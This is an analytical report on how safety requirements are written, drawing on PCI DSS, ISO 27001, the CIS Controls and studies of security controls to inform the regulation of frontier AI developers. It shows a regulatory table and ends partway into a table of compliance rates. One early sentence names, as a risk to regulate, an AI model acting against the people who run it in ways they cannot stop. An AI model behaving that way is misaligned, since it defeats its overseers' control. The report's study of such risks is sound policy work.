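# Prescriptive controls or risk-process requirements: what other safety standards show, and what suits frontier AI

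## Three ways to write a safety requirement, and how to tell whether it works

A safety standard is a set of written requirements for lowering the chance that a firm's work harms people. Governments write some standards into law. Trade bodies and standards organisations publish many more, which firms adopt because a customer, an insurer or a business partner insists. Drafters must decide how to phrase each requirement. For example, a rule for a gas pipeline can specify the grade of steel, require the operator to study where the pipe might fail and act on the findings, or forbid leaks and let the operator decide how to prevent them.

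Governments that want to make advanced AI safer now face the same choice. They are mainly concerned with frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model might cause severe harm by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out large-scale cyberattacks, or acting against the wishes of the people who run it in ways they can no longer stop. Many of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit such risks. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

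### Naming a safeguard, a process or a result

A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place, such as two-factor login or encryption. A prescriptive requirement names the control and often specifies how to use it. A process-based requirement obliges a firm to assess, plan for, treat and review its own risks, but lets the firm choose the controls. An outcome-based requirement sets the result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it.

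A standard can contain both a prescriptive requirement and an outcome-based alternative to it. Requirement 8.3.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, is prescriptive. A firm that handles card data must lock a user's account after at most ten failed logins, for at least 30 minutes or until it has confirmed the user's identity. The Council also states the objective, which is that an attacker must be unable to get in by guessing passwords online. A firm may instead meet that objective by its own method, without the ten-attempt lock, in which case the requirement it follows is outcome-based.

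The Council supplies the assessor's test for the ten-attempt lock, which is to read the configuration settings, but the assessor has to devise a test for a firm's own method. The Council intends this "customized approach" for firms with mature risk management. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains that a firm taking this approach must also carry out a targeted risk analysis, which is a process-based requirement. A single rule about failed logins therefore involves all three types of requirement.

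ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, is almost entirely process-based. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), requires an organisation to write down its own criteria for which risks it will accept. The organisation must then list its risks, name an owner for each, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, and choose controls. It must compare those controls with a list of possible controls in an annex and justify the result in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The policies, roles, audits and reviews it uses to run this process make up its management system. An organisation is certified if an outside assessor states that it meets the standard.

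The CIS Controls have the opposite reputation. The Center for Internet Security divides its 18 controls into 153 smaller "safeguards". Its *CIS Critical Security Controls* (2025) calls them "prescriptive", and many are. For example, safeguard 6.5 requires two-factor login on every administrator account that supports it. But safeguard 7.1 calls for a firm to set up and maintain a documented process for managing software vulnerabilities, and safeguard 7.2 calls for a risk-based strategy for fixing them. A firm can also use the controls inside an ISO 27001 management system, as GÉANT, the association of European research networks, suggests in its guidance for members. A comparison of "CIS firms" with "ISO firms" may therefore count some firms in both groups.

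### The National Academies grid

The usual labels do not fit such mixtures well. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, proposed a cleaner scheme in its 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. The immediate reason was growing interest in rules that require management systems, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* bases the scheme on two distinctions.

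Safety requirements can differ in two ways. The first is whether the regulator commands an action (the means) or a result (the end). The second is whether a rule targets a single contributor to the problem (micro) or the problem itself (macro). American car regulation has both micro and macro rules. The safety regulator issues hundreds of separate standards for lights, brakes, stability and so on, each aimed at one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, the same agency ignores weight and engine size and sets an average for the manufacturer's whole fleet.

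The table gives one of the committee's examples for each cell, then places the standards discussed above and frontier safety frameworks according to where most of their requirements fall.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve. *CIS Controls; PCI DSS as written* | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels. *PCI DSS, customized approach* |
| **Macro** | Establish and run a safety management programme. *ISO/IEC 27001; frontier safety frameworks* | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *Legal liability after an accident* |

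Prescriptive requirements are micro-means, process-based ones are macro-means, and outcome-based ones cover the whole right-hand column. These placements call for some caution because the committee designed its grid for binding government commands. ISO 27001 and the CIS Controls are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and card companies and their banks decide who must follow PCI DSS. A frontier safety framework is an even less natural fit because the developer writes it. It fits the grid best when a law requires developers to have one. In the framework, a developer can make promises of any type, such as to use a named security control once a model crosses a threshold (micro-means) or to keep its safeguards strong enough to pass a specified test (micro-ends).

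The grid also clears up a confusion about the term "performance-based". People in the field use it for both emission limits and management-system rules, presumably because both leave firms some freedom, but a management-system rule doesn't set a level of performance. The National Academies committee pointed out that such a rule is prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since it specifies how managers should manage.

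Inspectors can check micro-means rules easily, but these rules address the harm only indirectly and leave firms little room to adopt better methods. Micro-ends rules target something closer to the harm and give firms more freedom, but they work only if someone can measure the result reliably at an acceptable cost. Regulators can use macro-means rules where nobody can measure the result directly, but they then need inspectors who can judge a firm's plan, and small firms may lack the staff to write a good one. Macro-ends rules target the harm itself and mostly work through penalties after it occurs. Firms may assume that the accident will not happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what they can pay. For severe AI harms, that limit is a close to decisive objection to relying on liability alone, because no AI company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

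These are expectations more than findings. In the *Summary Assessment* that closes the National Academies' 2018 report, the committee complained that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking on what works and under which conditions.

### One rule against theft, written three ways

A model's weights are the trained numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's monitoring, and can strip out its safety training. RAND, an American research institute, has compared existing security regimes with this danger in mind. An invented rule is enough to show how the three forms differ. Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its strongest model on servers in two data centres, and a few dozen engineers have accounts that can read the files.

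A prescriptive rule might read: *the developer must require two-factor login with a physical key on every account that can read the weights, lock an account after ten failed logins, and encrypt the weights wherever it stores them.* The inspector asks for the list of accounts, picks a sample without the developer's help, reads the settings and watches an engineer log in. Two inspectors should reach the same answer. But a developer could comply fully and still have its weights stolen by a method the rule doesn't cover. An engineer who takes a bribe already has a key and a valid account, and an outsider may find a flaw in the software that loads the model.

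A process-based version of the rule might read: *the developer must identify how someone could steal the weights, rate each method by likelihood and consequence, choose and operate controls that bring the risk down to a level it has justified in writing, and repeat the exercise every six months and before it trains a larger model.* The inspector then checks whether the risk assessment covers a bribed engineer, whether the planned controls exist on the servers, and whether managers acted on the last review. This version covers threats that nobody thought to write into law, and it stays relevant when the developer changes its systems. But it depends heavily on judgement. A developer might rate theft by a foreign intelligence service as unlikely and accept the risk, and under ISO 27001 the organisation sets its own criteria for accepting risk. An inspector who knows less about the servers than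 the engineers do will find that rating hard to dispute.

An outcome-based requirement can be broad or narrow. A broad one is *no unauthorised person may obtain a copy of the weights.* The inspector has almost nothing to check until a theft is discovered, which may never happen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A fine would not recover the copy. A narrow requirement sets a test: *a hired team of professional attackers, with eight weeks and an ordinary employee's access, must fail to copy the weights.* The inspector appoints the team and reads its report. A pass is evidence about the defences as a whole, including the parts that no list of controls covers, but only against attackers of roughly that skill. A state can spend far longer than eight weeks, and someone has to keep making the test harder as attackers get better tools.

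A regulator could use the login and encryption rule as a minimum, the risk assessment to find what that rule misses, and the hired attackers to test both. Using all three costs more than using one, but a frontier developer can afford it more easily than a small shop that takes cards.

### When a process rule should do better

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) try to work out in advance which type of rule suits which industry. They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they regulate. Process-based rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules to acting, and outcome-based rules to output. They also ask how costly each option is for a government that knows less than the firms it regulates.

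An outcome-based rule is workable if the government can cheaply measure the harmful output, or something that tracks it closely. A prescriptive rule is workable if firms are similar and their technology is stable, because a regulator can then find one good method and require every firm to use it. Neither works well when results are hard to monitor and firms differ widely or change fast, and the case for a process-based rule is strongest under those conditions.

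If this is right, process-based rules should do comparatively well in settings like chemical plants, where no two sites are alike and disasters are rare. Short prescriptive lists should do comparatively well where thousands of organisations run similar computers and face similar attacks, even if nobody can count the attacks accurately. Evidence from other industries can test both predictions.

Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can apply their two conditions to separate parts of a problem, so frontier AI could warrant both kinds of rule. Process-based rules seem to suit the models themselves, because the technology changes within months and the worst outcomes have no track record to measure. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, favours process-based rules for AI in general. But a prescriptive rule could suit the security of model weights, because logins, encryption and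 data-centre doors differ much less between AI developers, and change much more slowly, than methods for testing what a new model can do.

However, a process-based rule works only if firms have a reason to plan honestly and carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer set this out in a small model. A firm expects a penalty *P1* if it makes no plan, and *P2* if it makes a plan but does not carry it out. Planning costs *C*. Carrying out the plan brings the firm a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has only an expectation, *E(M)*. It will make a plan if *E(M)* − *C* > −*P1*, and will then carry it out if *M* > −*P2*.

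If *E(M)* − *C* and *M* are both positive, firms regulate themselves and the government need not intervene. If planning looks like a waste of money but acting on the plan turns out to pay, the government only needs to penalize firms that fail to plan. Massachusetts based its law on toxic chemicals on this idea, requiring firms to write plans but not to follow them. If planning looks worthwhile but the remedy turns out to cost firms more than it returns, they will plan voluntarily but won't act unless the regulator enforces the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, which is also the hardest, neither planning nor acting pays, so the regulator must enforce both.

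Enforcement can also backfire. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a fix that benefits only the public, and the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, *E(M)* drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. A frontier developer is in much the same position if a test that reveals a dangerous capability obliges it to buy expensive safeguards. Rules of this kind therefore need to require testing, with a penalty for not testing that is large enough to outweigh the incentive to avoid it.

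Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that make other rules impractical also make it hard for an inspector to tell good management from bad.

### From a rule on paper to less harm

A rule reduces harm only if firms adopt it, their staff turn it into safeguards that work, and those safeguards stop events that would otherwise have hurt someone. Most published figures describe the early steps, because certificates and audit results are easy to count.

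An organisation can conform to a standard without having the safeguard in place. GÉANT tells its members that an ISO 27001 treatment plan may include a control that they have selected but not yet implemented. This is a sensible way to get started, but it makes a certificate weak evidence of which controls are in operation. Researchers call it decoupling when the gap becomes permanent and a firm holds the certificate or written policy without changing its daily practice.

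Treating compliance as a measure of safety can therefore make a rule look better or worse than it is. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse and control their own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer report that officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The programme failed on compliance, but the department's samples showed Salmonella down by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from the seven main foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The incomplete plans may still have done some good, or something else may have made food safer in those years. Coglianese and Lazer note that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

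Comparing adopters with non-adopters to solve that problem introduces selection effects, which are differences between the two groups that existed before adoption. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are careful, with a 2% chance of a breach each year, and half are careless, with a 6% chance. A new certificate has no effect on security, but 400 of the careful firms obtain it and only 100 of the careless ones do. The certified firms will then have a breach rate of 2.8% a year, compared with 5.2% for the others, so the useless certificate appears to cut breaches almost in half. To avoid this, a researcher can follow the same firms before and after adoption, alongside similar firms that never adopt. The effects of compulsory rules are easier to measure, particularly when the law applies above a fixed size or quantity and a firm's diligence doesn't affect whether it must comply.

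Security data can also mislead in the opposite direction, making a control look worse than it is, because many firms buy protection after an attack. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms have two-factor login and none of them suffers a breach, while 100 of the other 700 do. Then 80 of those 100 firms buy two-factor login. A survey at the end of the year will find that 21% of firms with two-factor login had a breach, against 3% of firms without it, and a careless reader will conclude that the control makes breaches more likely. Correcting this error requires the dates of purchase and breach, which many surveys do not collect.

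Better security can also raise the number of incidents a firm knows about. The Center for Internet Security warns that attackers sometimes control machines unnoticed for months or years when nobody analyses the logs. A firm that starts analysing its logs may therefore report more incidents than in any earlier year, even though it is becoming safer.

With frontier AI, the last step is the hardest to observe because there is no rate to compare for a catastrophe that has not happened. The National Academies committee faced the same problem with oil platforms and pipelines, and suggested that regulators and industry collect data on near misses and other warning signs. For theft of model weights, these could include thwarted break-ins or former employees' accounts that still worked. The committee thought such data could help a regulator see whether its rules were having any effect, but that the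 link to major accidents might be too weak to support a legally binding target.

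## The CIS Controls and other short lists of security basics

Ordinary computer break-ins happen often enough to be counted, so they offer a fairer test of prescriptive requirements than once-in-a-generation disasters. Computer security also largely meets Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for a prescriptive list. The most careful research so far links basic controls to fewer incidents, but the margin of error is wide, and some of the effect may come from the firms' diligence rather than the controls.

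### How experts choose the controls

The CIS Controls date from 2008, when a loose group of companies, government agencies and individual experts tried to agree on the most important defences. Volunteers still write them. The Center for Internet Security, in its *CIS Critical Security Controls FAQ*, calls revision "an informal community process", in which practitioners share what they know about current attacks and agree on controls that would stop them. The Center acknowledges that there is "no magic to the number 18" and that nobody can yet work out from attack data which set of controls best balances protection against cost.

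Volunteers also sorted the 153 safeguards into three implementation groups by cost and difficulty. The first group, which the Center for Internet Security calls "essential cyber hygiene", is for every organisation. The other two add safeguards for organisations that hold more sensitive data or expect more skilled attackers. For example, a safeguard that lets only approved scripts run appears only in the third group, according to the Center's *CIS Critical Security Controls Navigator*. A firm that stops after the first group has the cheapest safeguards, which may not be the most effective.

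Experts find it easier to endorse controls than to rank them. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey in which 30 security practitioners rated the 20 controls in the edition then current. Every control was rated effective or very effective by a majority. Each practitioner could also name up to three controls as the best, and no control got more than seven votes. The practitioners didn't give higher ratings to the controls they thought firms used most. If anything, they rated a control slightly higher when they thought it was rarer.

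Since 2020 the Center has also checked its list against published reports of attacks. One of its main sources is the annual breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company. In the 2026 report, attackers most often got in through software flaws, and 39% of breaches involved the abuse of logins. The controls already cover both, but this agreement is not independent confirmation of the list, because the two organisations are close. The Center for Internet Security reports in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that it has contributed to Verizon's report for 13 years, and Verizon recommends the CIS Controls by name. The lead engineer of Verizon's report used to run projects on the Controls at the Center, according to the speaker notes for the Center's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026).

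The Center for Internet Security revises the list every few years. It was using version 7.1 in mid-2020 and version 8 by September 2021, and it published version 8.1 in June 2024. The changes listed in *CIS Critical Security Controls v8.1* (2024) are mostly corrected typos, clearer descriptions and new glossary entries. The Center was still issuing guides to that version in November 2026.

The British and Australian governments have produced shorter lists that a small firm can complete. Britain's Cyber Essentials is a certification scheme with five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. Firms need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. Australia's Essential Eight is published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Like Cyber Essentials, its 2023 edition emphasises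 updates, two-factor login and limits on administrators' accounts, but it has no separate control for firewalls. It adds regular backups and a rule that computers may run only approved programs. Firms pass or fail Cyber Essentials, whereas the Essential Eight grades organisations by maturity level.

### A survey of Israeli firms

Comparing firms that have these controls with firms that lack them shows little about whether the controls work, because firms buy protection after an attack and likely targets buy more of it. Gandal, Moore and colleagues partly addressed this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They are academics in Israel and the United States, with public research grants and no product to sell. They used a survey that the Israeli statistics bureau ran in 2020–21 for the National Cyber Directorate, Israel's cybersecurity agency.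 The bureau approached 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, excluding those in finance, health, education and agriculture. The law required firms to respond, and 2,020 did.

The directorate had published guidance on cyber defence in June 2017. Gandal and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew about it. The bureau had given each firm a list of 20 security measures and asked which it used, and the average among these firms was 15. Gandal and colleagues picked out six as basic:

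- a strong password policy
- prompt software updates
- two-factor login
- software that detects malware
- systems that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption of data, files and email

Only 37% of the firms had all six. In the same survey, 46% told the bureau they had dealt with at least one cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

Firms with more controls had more incidents, which at first sight suggests that the controls do harm. The pattern held even after Gandal and colleagues adjusted for size, revenue, industry and use of the internet. Each extra control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basics was associated with a 9.5 percentage point higher chance.

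To estimate the causal effect of controls on incidents, they used the 2017 guidance as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many controls a firm has but is otherwise unconnected with its chance of an incident. Of the 993 firms, 384 said they had fully implemented the guidance, and 609 had done so partly or not at all. The guidance came out well before the months for which firms reported incidents, so firms that followed it had probably installed their controls before those attacks, whereas many of the others may have installed theirs in response.

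The simplest version of the calculation needs only four averages. Among firms that had fully implemented the guidance, 42% had an incident, against 49% of the rest. The first group had 15.8 controls on average and the second 14.7. If the extra controls explain the whole difference in incidents, the effect of one control is:

(0.42 − 0.49) / (15.8 − 14.7) = −0.07 / 1.1 ≈ −0.064

Each control would lower the chance of an incident by about 6.4 percentage points, and going from 13 controls to 18 would lower it by about 32. The full regression adjusts for the firms' characteristics and gives a smaller effect of 4.7 points per control, or about 23 for the same five controls. That 23-point difference is the drop from 81% to 58% that Gandal and colleagues report for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services. The adjusted effect is presumably smaller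 because firms that followed the guidance were slightly less attractive targets. For instance, fewer of them were manufacturers, and fewer used cloud services.

Gandal and colleagues repeated the calculation using the six basics instead of the number of controls. For the riskiest firms, having all six cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals worked out from their standard errors.

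| | One extra control | All six basics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | +2.3 | +9.5 |
| Using the guidance as an instrument | −4.7 | −37.9 |
| 95% interval for the instrumental estimate | −10.2 to +0.8 | −81 to +5 |

The drop to 42% is more striking than the drop to 58%, but it is not additional evidence, because both come from the same comparison. After adjustment, firms that followed the guidance were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have an incident. They had 1.24 more controls on average, and dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives 4.7 points per control. They were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basics, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives 38 points for having all six.

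This second division assumes the six basics produced the whole effect. But firms with all six had 18 controls on average, and firms without all six had 13, so the basics usually came with several other controls. The 23-point figure spreads the effect across all the controls and is safer to quote.

### What the Israeli figures can support

Both intervals in the table include zero. Gandal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09, which misses the usual 5% threshold. It would meet the threshold if one assumed in advance that controls cannot make incidents more likely, which is reasonable for passwords and updates. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly believable, but its size is very uncertain.

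An incident in this survey also need not have caused any harm. The bureau told firms to count attempted attacks as well as successful ones, provided staff had to deal with them. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm, which would be around 45 of the 993, so Gandal and colleagues could not analyse harm. They suggest firms find the cost of an attack hard to estimate, so the true share may be higher. Counting attempts could also hide some of the benefit of a control. If a thief with a stolen password fails at the two-factor login and staff spend a day investigating, the firm has had an incident even though the control worked.

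The choice of instrument is harder to defend. The guidance runs to more than 140 pages, and Gandal and colleagues do not believe that every firm claiming to have implemented it followed every instruction. They treat the claim as a sign of vigilance. Their method works only if vigilance reduces incidents solely through the controls that the survey counted. They call this assumption "quite reasonable", but it seems doubtful. A vigilant firm probably also sets its controls up properly, checks that they still work and pays attention to warnings, and a list of yes-or-no questions records none of this.

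Among firms with all six basics, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, against 65% of those that had not. Among firms without all six, the figures were 38% and 41%. Gandal and colleagues think the 18-point gap among firms with all six reflects timing, because many of those that had not implemented the guidance bought their controls after an attack. But the raw figures also fit another explanation, that firms reporting the same six controls run them with very different care.

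Gandal and colleagues accept that the instrument is imperfect. Some firms may have turned to the guidance because they were attacked, which they reckon makes the estimated benefit too small. If vigilant firms also protect themselves in ways the list doesn't cover, the estimate would be too large. The survey does not show which error is bigger.

The study's instrument was a long government methodology for organising a firm's defences, which looks more like a process than a list, so supporters of process-based requirements could cite the study with almost as much justice as supporters of prescriptive ones. It is good evidence that firms that take security seriously, and end up with more controls, have fewer incidents, but much weaker evidence that a careless firm would get the same benefit if a regulator ordered it to install the six basics.

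### Counting the attacks that a list could stop

The Center for Internet Security analyses attacks instead of observing firms. Its Community Defense Model starts from five common types of attack, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For each type, analysts list the techniques attackers use, drawing on ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. They then work out which safeguards defend against each technique.

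The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Introduces v2.0 of the CIS Community Defense Model* reports that, by this method, the first implementation group defends against 77% of the techniques used in the five attack types, and the full set of safeguards defends against 91%. For ransomware, the figures are 78% and 92%. The experts who score the safeguards also help write them. The Center is a non-profit and lets firms use the list free for their own security, but it sells memberships and tools built around the list, so it has a reason to want high scores.

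The scores also depend on how the analysts count. In the first version of the model, the basic group covered 100% of the techniques insiders use to misuse their access, as Mitchell reported in *Center for Internet Security white paper matches controls to cyber attack techniques* (2020). A year later the Center for Internet Security (2021) put the figure at 86%. In between, the Center had published a new edition of the list and begun to score techniques in finer detail, a change it describes in *CIS Community Defense Model v2.0…Coming to a Computer Near You*.

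Even a correct figure of 77% would not mean that a firm stops 77% of attacks. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker knows one technique for each. If each technique has a 77% chance of being one that the firm's safeguards block, all five will get through about once in 1,550 attempts. Now suppose the attacker knows ten techniques for each step and needs only one of them to work. The attacker then has about a 68% chance of getting through all five steps, even though the firm's coverage is the same. The Center plans to show at what stage of an attack each safeguard would stop the intruder in a third version, announced for 2026. That should help, although it would still be a model.

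In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues at the University of Bristol studied real attacks. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, of which 45 had enough detail to use. For each incident, one researcher drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that led to the breach, and marked where a control could have interrupted the attack. A second researcher checked the diagram.

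In 25 of the 45 cases, the five Cyber Essentials controls alone could have stopped the attack at its earliest steps. Another 19 cases needed those controls combined with others, such as staff training or log monitoring, and one needed only other controls. When the researchers counted the whole first phase of each attack, the five controls alone were enough in only 17 cases, and the other 28 needed a combination.

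These judgements were made with hindsight, on the assumption that each control would have been in place and working. All 45 organisations had suffered an incident, so the sample leaves out attacks that a control stopped. Badva and colleagues also did not compare certified firms with uncertified ones. They have little obvious stake in the result, though one of them, Awais Rashid, is an editor of the reference work they recommend for training assessors.

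Which control looks important can depend on where a study gets its cases. Badva and colleagues found security updates relevant in 19 of the 45 Bristol incidents, or 42%. They contrast this with 87.5% in a 2015 Lancaster University study, which started from a list of 200 known software flaws. Updates are the usual fix for such flaws, so they were bound to score highly in that study. Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant in 39 of the Bristol incidents, many of which began with a deceptive email.

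Badva and colleagues would like Cyber Essentials to also cover backups, training and monitoring. But they concede that controls which depend on people's behaviour are hard to measure, and therefore hard to add to such a scheme. An assessor can read a firewall's settings in minutes but needs much longer to find out whether staff would fall for a well-written email. A prescriptive list will therefore tend to favour controls that are easy to inspect over ones like training, which was relevant in 23 of the 45 incidents.

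### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a closer measure of harm, because a firm seldom contacts its insurer unless something has gone wrong. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan matched American claims from November 2020 to November 2021 with questionnaires in which firms had described their own security. It divided the chance of a claim among firms without a control by the chance among firms with it, so a ratio above one favours the control. Some of the "claims" were only notices to the insurer about events that caused no insured loss.

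The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that apply secure settings to computers and restore them if someone changes them. But 96% of firms said they had such tools, so the ratio depends on the other 4%, which would be 40 firms in a sample of 1,000. Firms without such a common tool probably lack many other protections too, and Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so the ratio may overstate the tools' benefit.

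Two-factor login did surprisingly badly. For administrators' accounts the ratio was 0.85, meaning that firms with the control were about 18% more likely to have a claim than firms without it. Marsh McLennan reads this as no discernible effect, and argues that two-factor login has to be in place everywhere to work. Firms that required it for remote access, for administrators and for their most sensitive data had a better ratio, 1.44. That explanation is plausible, but the low ratio could also be because firms added the login after an attack or because they were likely targets. Marsh McLennan treats ratios above one as effects of the control and ratios below one as the absence of an effect, but the same selection effects could be distorting both.

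Marsh's newer analysis, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), has more detail about how firms use each control. In it, each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with software that detects and responds to intrusions was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, covering every machine would be associated with a likelihood about a third lower than covering none. Two-factor login that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than weaker kinds. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

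The last figure makes the other two harder to trust, because a rehearsal prepares staff to respond to a break-in but does not itself prevent one. Marsh suggests that planning leads firms to improve their other defences, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) similarly reports that exercises often prompt further investment. Alternatively, well-run firms may be more likely to hold rehearsals and would have had fewer breaches anyway. If good management alone can produce a 13% difference, it could also produce differences of 9% or 10% for the technical controls.

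Marsh earns money by arranging insurance and advising firms on risk. It wants to know what prevents claims, but it also has an interest in persuading clients that more controls will make them easier to insure. Firms answering the questionnaires have a reason to overstate their controls, because insurers now treat Marsh's 12 key controls as a minimum for cover, and a firm that admits to lacking one risks a higher premium or a refusal. If firms do overstate them, useful controls will tend to look less effective than they are.

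### Ranking safeguards by the evidence

A town council with one computer technician can't install 153 safeguards and needs to know which dozen to start with. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) faced this problem when it built a security assessment for the state's local governments. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how its researchers looked for systematic studies of what works. They rejected many sources, including government ones, because their methods weren't publicly documented, and kept three: the Community Defense Model, a Microsoft report on digital defence and Australia's Essential Eight.

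CACR gave each CIS safeguard one point for each of three sources that included it. Twelve safeguards scored highest. Three of them require two-factor login in different places, two concern anti-malware software, and another calls for a backup kept separate from the main systems. The list is sensible, and CACR is open about how limited the research behind it is. But one of the sources is CIS's assessment of its own safeguards, another is a government agency's recommended list, and the third comes from a company that sells security software. A high score therefore shows that these bodies recommend the same safeguard, not that firms that adopt it suffer less harm.

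CACR later used the same method for industrial settings, where computers run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It drew on six sources instead of three and arrived at 22 safeguards, only four of which were among the original twelve. The new ones include equipment inventories, network separation and a written plan for handling incidents. Some of the difference must come from the change of sources, but the result suggests that even a list of basics has to fit the kind of system it protects.

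Secure configuration is one of the four safeguards on both lists, and it also did well in the Bristol cases and in Marsh McLennan's claims data. In the Center's own model, it is the most effective safeguard against the five attack types. In full, the safeguard requires a firm to "establish and maintain a documented secure configuration process" and to review it every year. So the item with the widest support on a list known for being prescriptive is a process requirement. The right settings differ by product, so the Center publishes them separately, in guides to more than 100 technologies. A regulator who wanted to write these settings into law would have to keep all of those guides up to date.

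## PCI DSS: detailed rules for card data

For two decades, card companies have kept a long list of named safeguards current and made firms follow it, as a regulator would have to do with the CIS Controls. Visa issued the first version of PCI DSS in December 2004, according to Verizon's *Payment Security Report* (2016). Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB later formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard. It applies to any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data, or whose systems could affect the security of that data.

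Its twelve requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, stored card data, encryption of data in transit, malware, software flaws, access rights, logins, physical access, logs, security testing and written policies. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts 252 smaller requirements under the twelve, with 417 test procedures, in version 3.2.1, which was in force from 2019 to March 2024. Many were very specific. For example, a firm had to install critical security patches within a month of release. In *Beyond PCI*, Breat recommends the standard as a base for meeting other security rules, partly because it is "prescriptive". Breat works for Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments.

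Even so, parts of the standard are process-based. When it requires a task "periodically", the firm uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to do it. The PCI Security Standards Council also tells assessors that a late quarterly check is not automatically a failure, as long as the firm has a working procedure for noticing missed checks and catching up.

The card brands enforce PCI DSS by contract. It is not a law, although a few American states refer to it in theirs. A shop that wants to take cards needs an account with an acquiring bank, which receives card payments on the shop's behalf. To keep the account, the shop has to report its compliance to the bank, which is accountable to the card brands.

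Card brands and banks require different proof of compliance depending on a merchant's size. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) sets out the usual levels. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by a Council-approved assessor. A merchant with under a million completes a self-assessment questionnaire and has an approved company scan its website from outside every quarter. Most merchants are small, so the scheme relies heavily on the scans and on honest answers. The longest merchant questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check only 31 of them.

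### Meeting the objective by other means

The PCI Security Standards Council added the customized approach in version 4.0, published in March 2022. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization* explains that firms had asked for more freedom to use new technology, which often didn't fit the existing tests.

An older exception lets a firm use a "compensating control" if a technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as written. About a quarter of the firms in Verizon's 2023 sample used at least one. A firm can use the customized approach without having such a constraint, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

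Suppose a retailer rebuilds every server from a clean copy each night and wants to do without anti-malware software. It would have to document how the rebuild meets the requirement's stated objective, analyse the risk, and test and maintain the control. The assessor would then design a test, perhaps planting a harmless file and checking whether it was gone by morning. An assessor who helped to design the rebuild could not assess it. The rebuild must protect card data at least as well as the written requirement would, and the retailer should expect more paperwork than if it had bought the software.

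Firms can't always use customized controls. Some requirements have no stated objective, so firms must meet them as written. Merchants that assess themselves can't use customized controls at all, according to Ground Labs, a company that sells security software. In practice, the Council offers outcome-based requirements to firms with a risk department and an outside assessor, and keeps the prescriptive list for everyone else. That seems sensible, because a corner shop has nobody to design a control or check it. But Verizon thought in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether version 4.0 would help firms keep their controls working.

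### What the compliance rates measure

Verizon has published compliance rates since 2010, and journalists and researchers often quote them. A firm counts as fully compliant if an assessor finds every applicable control in place at an interim check, some months before the annual assessment. The table's figures for the first two years come from the 2016 report, and the rest come from the 2024 report.

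| Year | Fully compliant firms | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2014 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
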